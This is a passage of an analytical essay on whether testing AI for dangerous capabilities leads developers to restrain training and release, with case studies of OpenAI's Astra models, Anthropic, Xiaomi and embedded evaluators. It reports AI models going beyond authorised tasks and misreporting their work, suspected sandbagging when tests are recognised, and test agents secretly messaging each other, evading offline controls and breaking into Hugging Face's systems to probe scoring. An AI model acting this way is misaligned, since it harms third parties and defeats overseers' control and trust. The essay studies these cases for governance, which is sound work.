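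Anthropic is not known to have halted training under the old pledge, so dropping the pledge may have changed little in practice. The episode shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary pledge to halt training before having to honor it. It is weaker evidence about whether testing for dangerous capabilities leads to restraint.

### Models that crossed a threshold

OpenAI's first High rating in biology changed its safeguards but little else. In June 2025 the company said its models were approaching the High threshold and described the protections it was preparing. The next month it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks, and treated it as High. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents, reproduces OpenAI's explanation that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold but was taking a precautionary approach. In August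 OpenAI gave the main reasoning model in GPT-5 the same rating and released it to the public.

The first High rating in cybersecurity had a similar result. OpenAI launched the programming model that received it, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026. The company says it has strengthened its protections against cyber misuse with each launch since.

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to selected organisations for defensive work and did not release it to the public.

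GPT-6 Astra is the first case in which a test result clearly affected development. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model. It paused any internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules. It also began monitoring every use of the model with software tools; it had previously required such monitoring only for certain training and tests. Eleven days later, many of the paused jobs had not restarted.

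OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI (2026) called it the most capable model it had broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards could wrongly interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. The rating therefore caused OpenAI some inconvenience and a delay of some weeks, but it did not stop the company from releasing the model.

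| Model | Finding | Training | Release | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High in biology | No known change | Went ahead | Ordinary customers, with more safeguards |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High in cyber | No known change | Went ahead | Ordinary customers, with more safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Strong cyber skills | No known change | No public release | Selected organisations |
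| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Critical in cyber | Some work paused | Delayed by weeks | Advanced cyber functions restricted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results on alignment tests | Further training planned | Cancelled | None |

Developers can also use restricted access to offer more of the capability that caused concern. On 5 November OpenAI gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which specialises in finding security flaws and turning them into attacks. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company planned to extend access within weeks to everyone approved for that tier. OpenAI says the model helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Defenders can use such findings to repair software before criminals attack it, and vetting customers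 is much safer than selling to anyone. But OpenAI was offering a specialised product with a Critical rating two months after the first such rating.

### A cancelled release

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a test stopping a release, but the test did not measure a dangerous capability. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026 but cancelled in late September because of poor results on alignment tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes went beyond its authorized task and did not always tell users accurately what it had done.

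The model was also better than its predecessor at finishing hard tasks, and the two changes may be connected. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI gave up a more capable product because it did not trust its behavior, and none of the company's capability ratings had led to that much restraint.

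The restraint was temporary. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that OpenAI intended to use the same base for further training. On 17 November, nearly two months after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It was rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and it was the first model OpenAI released with a High rating for helping to improve AI systems. By default, it refused more of the riskier cyber requests than GPT-6 Astra did, which made it less useful for permitted security work.

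In the example of the 1,000 risky options, a condemned option was either used or abandoned. AI developers can also alter a model and test it again. This is good if they fix the flaw, but a company that keeps adjusting a model until it passes may only have found a version that does well on the test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 partly because of inaccurate reporting. It compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra, so the results do not show how much the new model improved on GPT-6.1.

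### Incidents, governments and publicity

The longest known pauses in OpenAI's training followed incidents. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused much of the research in which its models could run code or reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

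OpenAI has explained the two-week pause in slightly different ways. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and the early evidence that Astra might be Critical. *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later, says the pause came after the break-in and was for strengthening the training systems. The break-in probably mattered more, because it had exposed a weakness in those systems. The test results gave OpenAI a further reason to fix that weakness before training a stronger model.

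A second stop involved a different model and was unrelated to Astra's rating. On 20 September, a research model in training got around the controls meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company should train its most advanced models with no live internet connection.

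Governments have restrained releases too. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners because the US government had asked it to. OpenAI had rated the model High under its own framework, but it had given earlier models the same rating and released them straight to the public, so the government's request explains the limited release. In November California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counted the Hugging Face break-in among 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. It is too early to say whether the lawsuit will change any release.

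The effect of publicity is harder to separate from the effect of testing. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in the same month that its chief executive, Sam Altman, joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development. Reporters were already examining the company's safety record. A year earlier, the same test results might have led to a quiet delay or to no action. Companies probably give bad findings more weight when they expect outsiders to ask about them.

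Almost everything known about these decisions comes from the companies' public statements. The canal commissioners admitted in private that drilling had changed their minds, but no comparable record exists for OpenAI or Anthropic. Companies have reasons to credit their own tests, since a firm that stops because of its own rules looks more responsible than one that stops after an accident. A Critical rating also draws attention to how powerful a model is. The California lawsuit may make internal documents public, and these would be much better evidence.

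Competition did not prevent the pauses of 2026, despite what an Anthropic executive had said in February. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training twice, and says this put it at a competitive disadvantage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, a decision the company describes as independent of any safety incident. So companies can slow down without a rival's agreement, at least for weeks, but these cases don't show whether they would do so for a year.

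### A trial with novices

Most biology evaluations test a model's knowledge, but the feared harm depends on what a person can do with its help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone, without instructions, on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and is used by researchers in gene therapy.

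Researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the software that normally blocks dangerous biology requests switched off. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in. The main measure was how many people finished the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

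Four people in the AI group finished all three (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about three-quarters in the completion rate to a 2.6-fold rise. If the models had doubled the rate, a trial of this size would probably not have detected it.

Other results suggested a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and AI users got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range was wide, from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source.

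The trial is the best public evidence that a model's high scores on biology exams can overstate how much it helps a beginner. It is weak evidence that today's models are harmless, because the participants used models from mid-2025. No known public trial of this kind has used a 2026 model. A stronger model might give correct sequences, and people may also have become better at using AI.

OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent its High rating while this trial was under way. If the company had waited for the result, it might have decided that extra safeguards were unnecessary, although the trial could not have ruled out a doubling of success. Treating the model as High on incomplete evidence seems sensible because unnecessary safeguards would do much less harm than a mistaken decision to omit them. The same argument would not so easily justify cancelling the model, because that would also have deprived everyone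 else of it.

### When the results are reassuring

A reassuring result removes a requirement, so it must make release somewhat easier. In the example of the 1,000 options, a pass raised the chance of use from 20% to 50%. AI companies already intend to release most of the models they finish, so a pass can't raise that chance much. It is more likely to reduce the protections on a model, because a company can release a model with fewer protections if it scores below a threshold.

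Good results from safeguard tests can allow a company to release a model. OpenAI could launch Astra because it believed its protections had reduced the risk enough, and it cited several tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave the models extremely hard tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding computer systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far.

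Later that month, however, the British government's AI Security Institute reported that, in a simulation, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks by tampering with software that other people relied on. Both this result and OpenAI's may be accurate, since the tests put the models in different situations. But anyone who had seen only OpenAI's results would have been too confident in Astra's behaviour.

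Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The new model's scores on some biology tests fell slightly, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model held back because it recognised that it was being tested. But the tests may have measured different skills, and a second outside group got mixed results. OpenAI kept the High rating, so it did not relax its existing biology safeguards because of the weak scores. Such scores would matter more if the company relied on them to decide that a model had not reached Critical.

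One remedy is to require developers to justify continuing, even when tests show no warning signs. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning. Ideally, these would amount to a safety case, as used in aviation, which is an argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. A developer would then have to explain why a low score was believable. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, and whoever wrote one inside the company would still be under pressure to finish it.

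At the start of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared standards requiring every company to prove its safeguards adequate before its models passed a set capability limit. This would answer the complaint that careful firms fall behind careless ones, but they did not say who would enforce the limits. They suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own figures, but outsiders cannot check them because the company calculated them with internal code.

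## Whether measuring dangerous AI capabilities helps to build them

Publishing a test lets outsiders check a company's claims about its model, which they can't do with OpenAI's internal figures. But a published test of a dangerous skill also gives other developers something to train on, and running the test can itself do damage. Other developers may also learn from the methods used to draw out a model's best performance, or spend more on a skill after seeing a rival's score.

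### Tests as training material

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This requires tasks that software can score quickly and reliably. An automatically scored evaluation already includes such tasks, so a developer can also use it for training.

The tasks also have to be the right difficulty. If a model makes 16 attempts and they all fail, or all succeed, the developer has no better attempt to reinforce. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has less than a 2% chance of getting a mix of successes and failures in 16 attempts, but one that succeeds 5% of the time has a 56% chance. Evaluators who want early warning of a dangerous skill look for tasks that models are just beginning to manage, which are also good for training.

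*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company Xiaomi on two new models, describes training of this kind. Cyber tasks made up 4% of the models' reinforcement learning, compared with 68% for programming. In each cyber task, the model got a real program and a description of a flaw in it, and had to produce an input that triggered the flaw. Xiaomi calls this a foundational skill for attacking computers. It chose the task partly because OSS-Fuzz, a project that looks for flaws in open-source software, could supply tens of thousands of confirmed examples.

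CyberGym, a published evaluation, tests the same skill. Xiaomi found that CyberGym's scoring could reject correct answers, so it designed a more reliable scorer for training and used the same method to correct the evaluation. The larger of the new models scored 94.0% on the corrected CyberGym, up from 40.0% for its predecessor. On ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 0.2% to 17.8%. The cyber tasks can't account for all of these gains, because Xiaomi changed much else between the two versions, and the score on a difficult programming test also rose from 19.0% to 71.9%.

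Xiaomi could probably have built its training tasks without CyberGym, since the flaws came from a project meant to make software safer. Other researchers have reused tests more directly. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) used software to turn public capture-the-flag challenges into practice environments for AI models. In these challenges, players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Models trained on just 486 good attempts beat strong alternatives by up to 9.9% on three cyber tests. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) says the field lacked rigorous environments for training agents "rather than just evaluating them", and offers a generator of code-breaking puzzles for both training and evaluation.

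The usual precaution is to keep tests out of the training data. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends writing new tests or disguising old ones so thoroughly that recognising them is harder than solving them. This keeps the scores meaningful, but it doesn't prevent a developer from training on similar tasks.

Realistic biology tests are harder to reuse for training. Software can mark an exam question instantly, but the trial that gave novices access to a laboratory took 39 sessions per person and produced only nine full successes. Nobody could repeat that thousands of times to train a model. Xiaomi lists scientific research among the fields where reliable scoring during training is difficult. But much of AI research is programming, which software can score, and Xiaomi presents its training as a step towards models that improve themselves. Reusing tests for training is therefore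 a more immediate concern for computer attacks and AI research than for laboratory work.

### The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test how AI systems handle unfamiliar problems. A model plays puzzle games on a grid of coloured squares, and nobody tells it the rules or the goal. Its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time. A model that needs twice as many moves as they do on a level scores 25% for that level.

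The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that people can solve every game, but that the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both models played through a minimal harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves, but they may not have used identical versions of it.

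This was a remarkable rise in six months, but publishing the test may not have caused it. Companies were training more capable models anyway, and nobody knows how Astra would have scored if the foundation had kept the test secret. The foundation had published only 25 of its 135 games. It calculated these scores from 55 others, which were harder and deliberately different, so Astra could not have achieved its score simply by memorising the published games.

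Publication might still have helped. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that a developer can ask a model to invent puzzles like the published ones, solve them and check the answers, then train the model on the successful reasoning. Doing this millions of times could raise scores even on hidden puzzles, if they resemble the public ones. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model used the tests' number code for colours, although the instructions had not mentioned it.

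Preparing for particular games doesn't always help with others. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Training on a vast number of invented games might work better than a harness designed around three games.

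ARC-AGI-3 is only indirect evidence about dangerous capabilities. Its games exclude language and outside knowledge, but making a virus or attacking a network requires a lot of both. The paper argues that today's models reason well only in fields they know, so getting better at the games may not make them better at biology.

ARC Prize also wants to influence research. It offered over $1 million in prizes in 2024 and describes its tests as part of a "feedback loop between emerging research questions and advances in AI capabilities". People who test for dangerous skills don't usually offer prizes for them, so even if ARC-AGI-3 were shown to have sped up progress, their tests would probably have a smaller effect.

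### Learning from the search for full performance

Testing a model's best performance can involve adding to its skills. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says testers should be able to train models on specialist material for biological tests and give them software tools for cyber tests. This is sensible advice, especially for a model that anyone will be able to download and modify. But testers who follow it may create a more dangerous version of the model than existed before and learn how to make it again.

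A better harness can raise a model's test score substantially. At its highest effort setting, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the ordinary harness and 98.6% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. The second run also cost about a third less. But OpenAI had designed those features for its own models, so in this case product development improved a test score rather than testing improving a product.

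According to *ARC-AGI-3*, researchers outside OpenAI first got GPT-3 to reason step by step by building software around it, and OpenAI eventually built the idea into a model called o1. The foundation expects the best general ideas from research on this kind of software, called a harness, to keep moving into commercial models. The example shows how a method could spread from a dangerous-capability evaluation, but not that one has, because the people who developed step-by-step reasoning wanted better answers and were not testing for danger.

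A general method, such as a better way for a model to keep notes, is more likely to spread than a trick that helps only with virus questions, because the general method also helps ordinary customers. Evaluators can slow this spread by keeping their methods private, but outsiders would then find it harder to judge whether the evaluators had tested the model properly.

### Scores as publicity

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it promoted some of the skills that had contributed to the model's Critical rating. It listed a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets through the stages of an attack, alongside Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 78.5% on ExploitBench. Astra's score was public even though most customers could not use its advanced cyber functions.

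Rivals use these scores too. Xiaomi compared its new models with those of OpenAI and Anthropic on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Companies had already used the ARC tests this way. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that four leading AI companies reported ARC scores when they released models in 2025.

Some people want testing to speed up the use of AI. *Accelerating AI Development with Cyber Arenas* (2025) argues that the US Department of Defense has been slow to adopt AI partly because it lacks suitable places to test it. Practice networks would let developers watch a system fail and retrain it, and would also build users' trust and speed up approval. A military buyer has more reason to buy a system that does well on a test of attacking or defending networks.

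These examples show that companies advertise and compare dangerous skills, but not that any company or government spent more because of a published score. A rival can learn much of the same information by using the product. Scores probably matter most when they reveal that something unexpected is possible, much as Shiro Ishii took a ban on biological weapons as evidence that they worked. People who defend computer networks can also use scores as a warning. A company could give that warning by announcing that a model had crossed a threshold, without publishing exact scores. This would give rivals less of a target, but outsiders would have less evidence to question the company's rating.

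### Harm during a test

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested on ExploitGym. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had reduced the usual safeguards to find out what its models could do. A research model that it never meant to release carried out most of the attack. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks seldom gave up, and some tried increasingly risky ways to get a passing score.

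METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack that broke into a real company. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the scoring software worked. Many already had the answers but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got them, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

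The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand long transcripts, so they may have missed things. They also depended on OpenAI for their data. The company says the agents obtained some of Hugging Face's private data and code but did not affect OpenAI's customers. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool had raised an alert about an earlier ExploitGym run on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the test and decided they did not need to stop it.

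After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs. It found three incidents in which its models had got into a real organisation's systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, all taking capture-the-flag tests run with the security firm Irregular. The test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

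Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a low rate, about one in 47,000, but a company that tests on this scale would reach 47,000 runs several times over. The rate is also a poor guide to future risk, because a single misunderstanding may explain all three incidents, and better isolation could prevent a repeat.

Testing was only partly to blame for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents had been communicating without permission and reaching the internet during ordinary training since May, so the company would have had a problem even without the ExploitGym test. But that test combined reduced safeguards with impossible tasks, and OpenAI says the protections on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Evaluators can reduce this danger and still learn as much about a model if they isolate the test properly, remove broken tasks and let the model report that it is stuck.

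### Whether the skills would appear anyway

The strongest reply to these worries is that dangerous skills come from general training. A model that programs well can probably find flaws in programs, whether or not anyone tests for it. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including ones that anyone can download, to match the abilities its agents showed in July. Cyber tasks were also a small part of Xiaomi's reinforcement learning, which cost $2.6 million for the larger model. If the cyber tasks cost about as much to run as the others, Xiaomi spent only about $100,000 on them. That could mean general training produced most of the cyber skill, or that such skill is cheap to add once a scored test exists.

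Scores in *MiMo-V2.6* give some support to both sides. DeepSWE tests programming, and the other three test cyber skills:

| Model | DeepSWE | CyberGym | ExploitGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6 Flash (smaller) | 67.9 | 95.1 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
| MiMo-V2.6 Pro (larger) | 71.9 | 94.0 | 17.8 | 47.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70.0 | Not given | 28.4 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.0 | Not given | 30.3 | 78.5 |
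| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0 | Not given | 22.1 | 70.0 |

General programming ability alone does not determine cyber skill. The last four models' DeepSWE programming scores are within about four points of one another, but their ExploitBench scores range from 47.9 to 78.5. Training aimed at cyber skills may explain some of the difference, and some models may also have refused to answer. Xiaomi ran or selected these comparisons itself.

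General ability also seems to matter, based on results from Xiaomi's own two models. The company describes the same mixture of training tasks for both. They did equally well on CyberGym, which resembles that training, but the larger model scored nearly three times as high on ExploitGym, which requires more than the cyber training taught directly. Training on a scored task may have helped the smaller model match the larger one on that task without giving it the wider skill. However, both models scored close to the maximum on CyberGym, so a difference between them may not have shown up in their scores.

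### A comparison that would settle it

A fair experiment would start with several dangerous skills that models currently perform about equally badly. Researchers would publish tests for a random selection of these skills, while keeping a second, matching set of questions secret. They would also write tests for the remaining skills but keep all of those secret. They would then give every test to each new generation of models.

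Suppose that over a year scores rise from 20% to 60% on the published tests, from 20% to 50% on secret questions about the same skills, and from 20% to 35% on other skills that the researchers measured in secret. General training would explain about 15 points of the 40-point rise on the published tests, and publishing the questions would explain another 10. The remaining 15 would come from developers working on the skills because public tests of them existed. If the skills would have appeared anyway, all three scores should rise by about the same amount.

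To estimate how much AI systems would have improved without a public test, researchers would need to measure skills for which no test had been announced. Comparing scores on published and secret questions would not be enough, because training on thousands of similar puzzles can raise both, as the ARC Prize Foundation thinks happened with its earlier tests.

*Minerva* (2026) trained four openly available models on defensive security tasks that software could check, then gave them 12 tests. The models improved most clearly on tasks that resembled the training, with some improvement on others. This shows that automatic scoring can direct a model's progress towards particular skills. But because the researchers had set out to train those skills, the study can't show how often publishing a test leads somebody else to train a model in the skills it measures.

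*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on realistic capture-the-flag challenges. The agents did best on common types of challenge and worst on those that required unusual discoveries or a long series of adjustments. Public examples of the common types may have helped the agents, but those challenges may also have been easier. The best model completed only 35% of the intermediate steps on average, though newer models have since improved greatly on other cyber tests.

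The full experiment would need an evaluator that companies trust with their models but can't persuade to reveal its questions. A company usually sees the questions when its model answers them, so the evaluator would also have to run the models on its own computers or keep replacing the questions with new ones of the same difficulty.

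## How far the historical lessons apply to AI capability research

The American canal commission had much of the independence that such an evaluator would need. Its members had no stake in nuclear explosives, and they reported before anyone had used one to dig a canal. Some of the historical lessons are hard to apply to AI because AI evaluators usually test a product that a company has already built, often a successor to models it is selling.

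### Five points of comparison

| Point | Nuclear excavation | Biological weapons | SRM | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already in use? | No American canal | Not by the United States in 1969 | No | Yes |
| Do researchers gain from use? | Yes, through budgets | Yes, through careers and budgets | Few academics do; Stardust does | Developers do; most outside evaluators don't |
| What does research yield? | Measurements and better explosives | Working weapons | Mostly predictions | Mostly scores, sometimes a more dangerous model |
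| How easily do results spread? | Slowly, since users need nuclear explosives | Easily, once someone publishes a method | Papers quickly, aircraft slowly | Tests and methods almost at once |
| How long to respond? | Years | Years for policy, days in an attack | About a decade for aircraft | Weeks or months |

The biggest difference is that AI developers already sell the models they evaluate. A government that has never tested stratospheric aerosol injection lacks knowledge and equipment it would need to deploy it. If all AI evaluation stopped, companies would keep selling the same models but know less about what those models could do. Halting the training of new models would prevent some future use, but that would mean stopping development, and evaluation is only a small part of development.

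This makes evaluation easier to justify than most research on dangerous technologies. In the example of the 1,000 risky options, the government would have used only 20% of them without research, and research stopped helping once the government ignored one warning in eight. Suppose AI developers would release 95% of their models if they did no testing, and would release every model that passed if they did. If testers catch 80% of the dangerous models, testing reduces harmful releases unless developers ignore about 94% of the warnings. These figures are also invented, and they leave out accidents during tests and any skills that rivals pick up from them. But when people are going to use a technology anyway, testing reduces harm even if they heed only an occasional warning.

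The American decision to give up biological weapons is a poor guide to what AI companies will do. A company that withdraws a popular model loses customers, a loss the US government did not face when it gave up its weapons. In an essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas lists features that seem to have encouraged restraint in the past, such as a long development path with no profitable product along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. He thinks all of these are weaker or missing in AI.

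The canal commission's change of mind is more encouraging, but the commission had a drilled sample of weak rock, which was hard to dispute. AI results are easier to dispute. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative much beyond the settings tested. A company that dislikes a finding can therefore question it in good faith.

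### Less time to respond

Case studies by AI Impacts suggest that limiting the use of a technology also slows its development, as happened with nuclear power. The group was unsure whether this would hold for AI, since developers might make dangerous progress with little deployment. Recent evidence from Anthropic supports that doubt. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and found that its models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had not released the AI systems behind the acceleration, so blocking their release would not have stopped the company's staff from using them.

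METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's own capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. At that speed, a rule written to cover a year of progress at the earlier rate would be out of date in about six months, or four to eight months across the range. This is one company's index, and progress elsewhere may be slower. But Anthropic finished training at least one new model, and probably two, during METR's study, whereas the canal commission could take five years because Panama's geology stayed the same.

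### When the test model is the danger

Some evaluation looks more like weapons development than measurement. A tester who removes a model's safeguards and trains it on specialist biology, to find out how much harm it could do, has built the kind of model people fear. This differs from the drilling in Panama, which was done to study a canal and didn't create one. The bird flu experiments are a closer comparison, because scientists made a more transmissible virus to learn whether one could exist.

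I think this objection is right about models that testers train to be especially dangerous. The calculation above assumed that a company would release the model anyway. These models wouldn't exist without the testing, so any chance that one escapes or that someone steals it is an added risk. The anthrax letters are also a reason to count everyone with access as a possible source of misuse.

The added risk depends on what is already available. If a company is about to let anyone download a model, attackers will soon be able to retrain it themselves, so a tester who does so first adds little danger. The risk is much greater when the original model is secret and far ahead of public ones. Unlike a published method, a test model disappears completely if its makers delete it before anyone copies it.

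American policy on pathogen research is a useful precedent because it covers experiments according to the results they could produce. A similar rule for AI could exempt ordinary testing and require independent review before anyone trains a model to be more dangerous.

### Norms and analogies

AI Impacts thinks the lesson most likely to apply to AI is that social norms are powerful, especially where they support enforceable regulation. It argues that the world would be much safer if people saw building AI in defiance of the rules the way they see building an unauthorised nuclear reactor.

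The group also gives three reasons for pessimism. The taboo on geoengineering worked in a small research field, but many people have already invested their careers in AI. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear power station early in its construction, whereas a data centre training a dangerous model may look like one updating a search engine. The danger from nuclear waste grows roughly with the number of power stations, while a single AI system might threaten the whole world. If so, regulation as successful as that of nuclear power would not be enough.

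Peterson and Nicholson (2026), in *When Governance Lags*, make the comparison in the other direction, using AI, gene editing and carbon removal to look for lessons about SRM. They think AI shows how governance struggles when several disruptive technologies develop at once. They warn that no analogy is perfect, that SRM need not follow the same path, and that earlier solutions may not transfer. They want the comparisons to provide "orientation rather than prediction", which is good advice for AI too. The table suggests being most careful with lessons that depend on keeping a technology out of use, because they apply badly to AI, which has paying customers. Lessons about who can overrule a developer may still apply.

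### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman soon promised the same at OpenAI. Amodei compared this to the way government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. But a bank supervisor's authority comes from the law. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies.

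Anthropic's arrangement with the outside evaluator METR goes further than most. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and much the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less favourable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

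Most of these evaluators do not gain from the use of AI, which is one of the four conditions that should help research restrain that use. METR accepts no payment for its work, although companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It is less clear whether Accenture, a consulting firm, meets the condition. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

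In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations to pilot embedded assessments. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the team members and can choose which staff they speak to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the pilot because OpenAI started it voluntarily.

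Apollo's terms offer some protection for unfavourable findings. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

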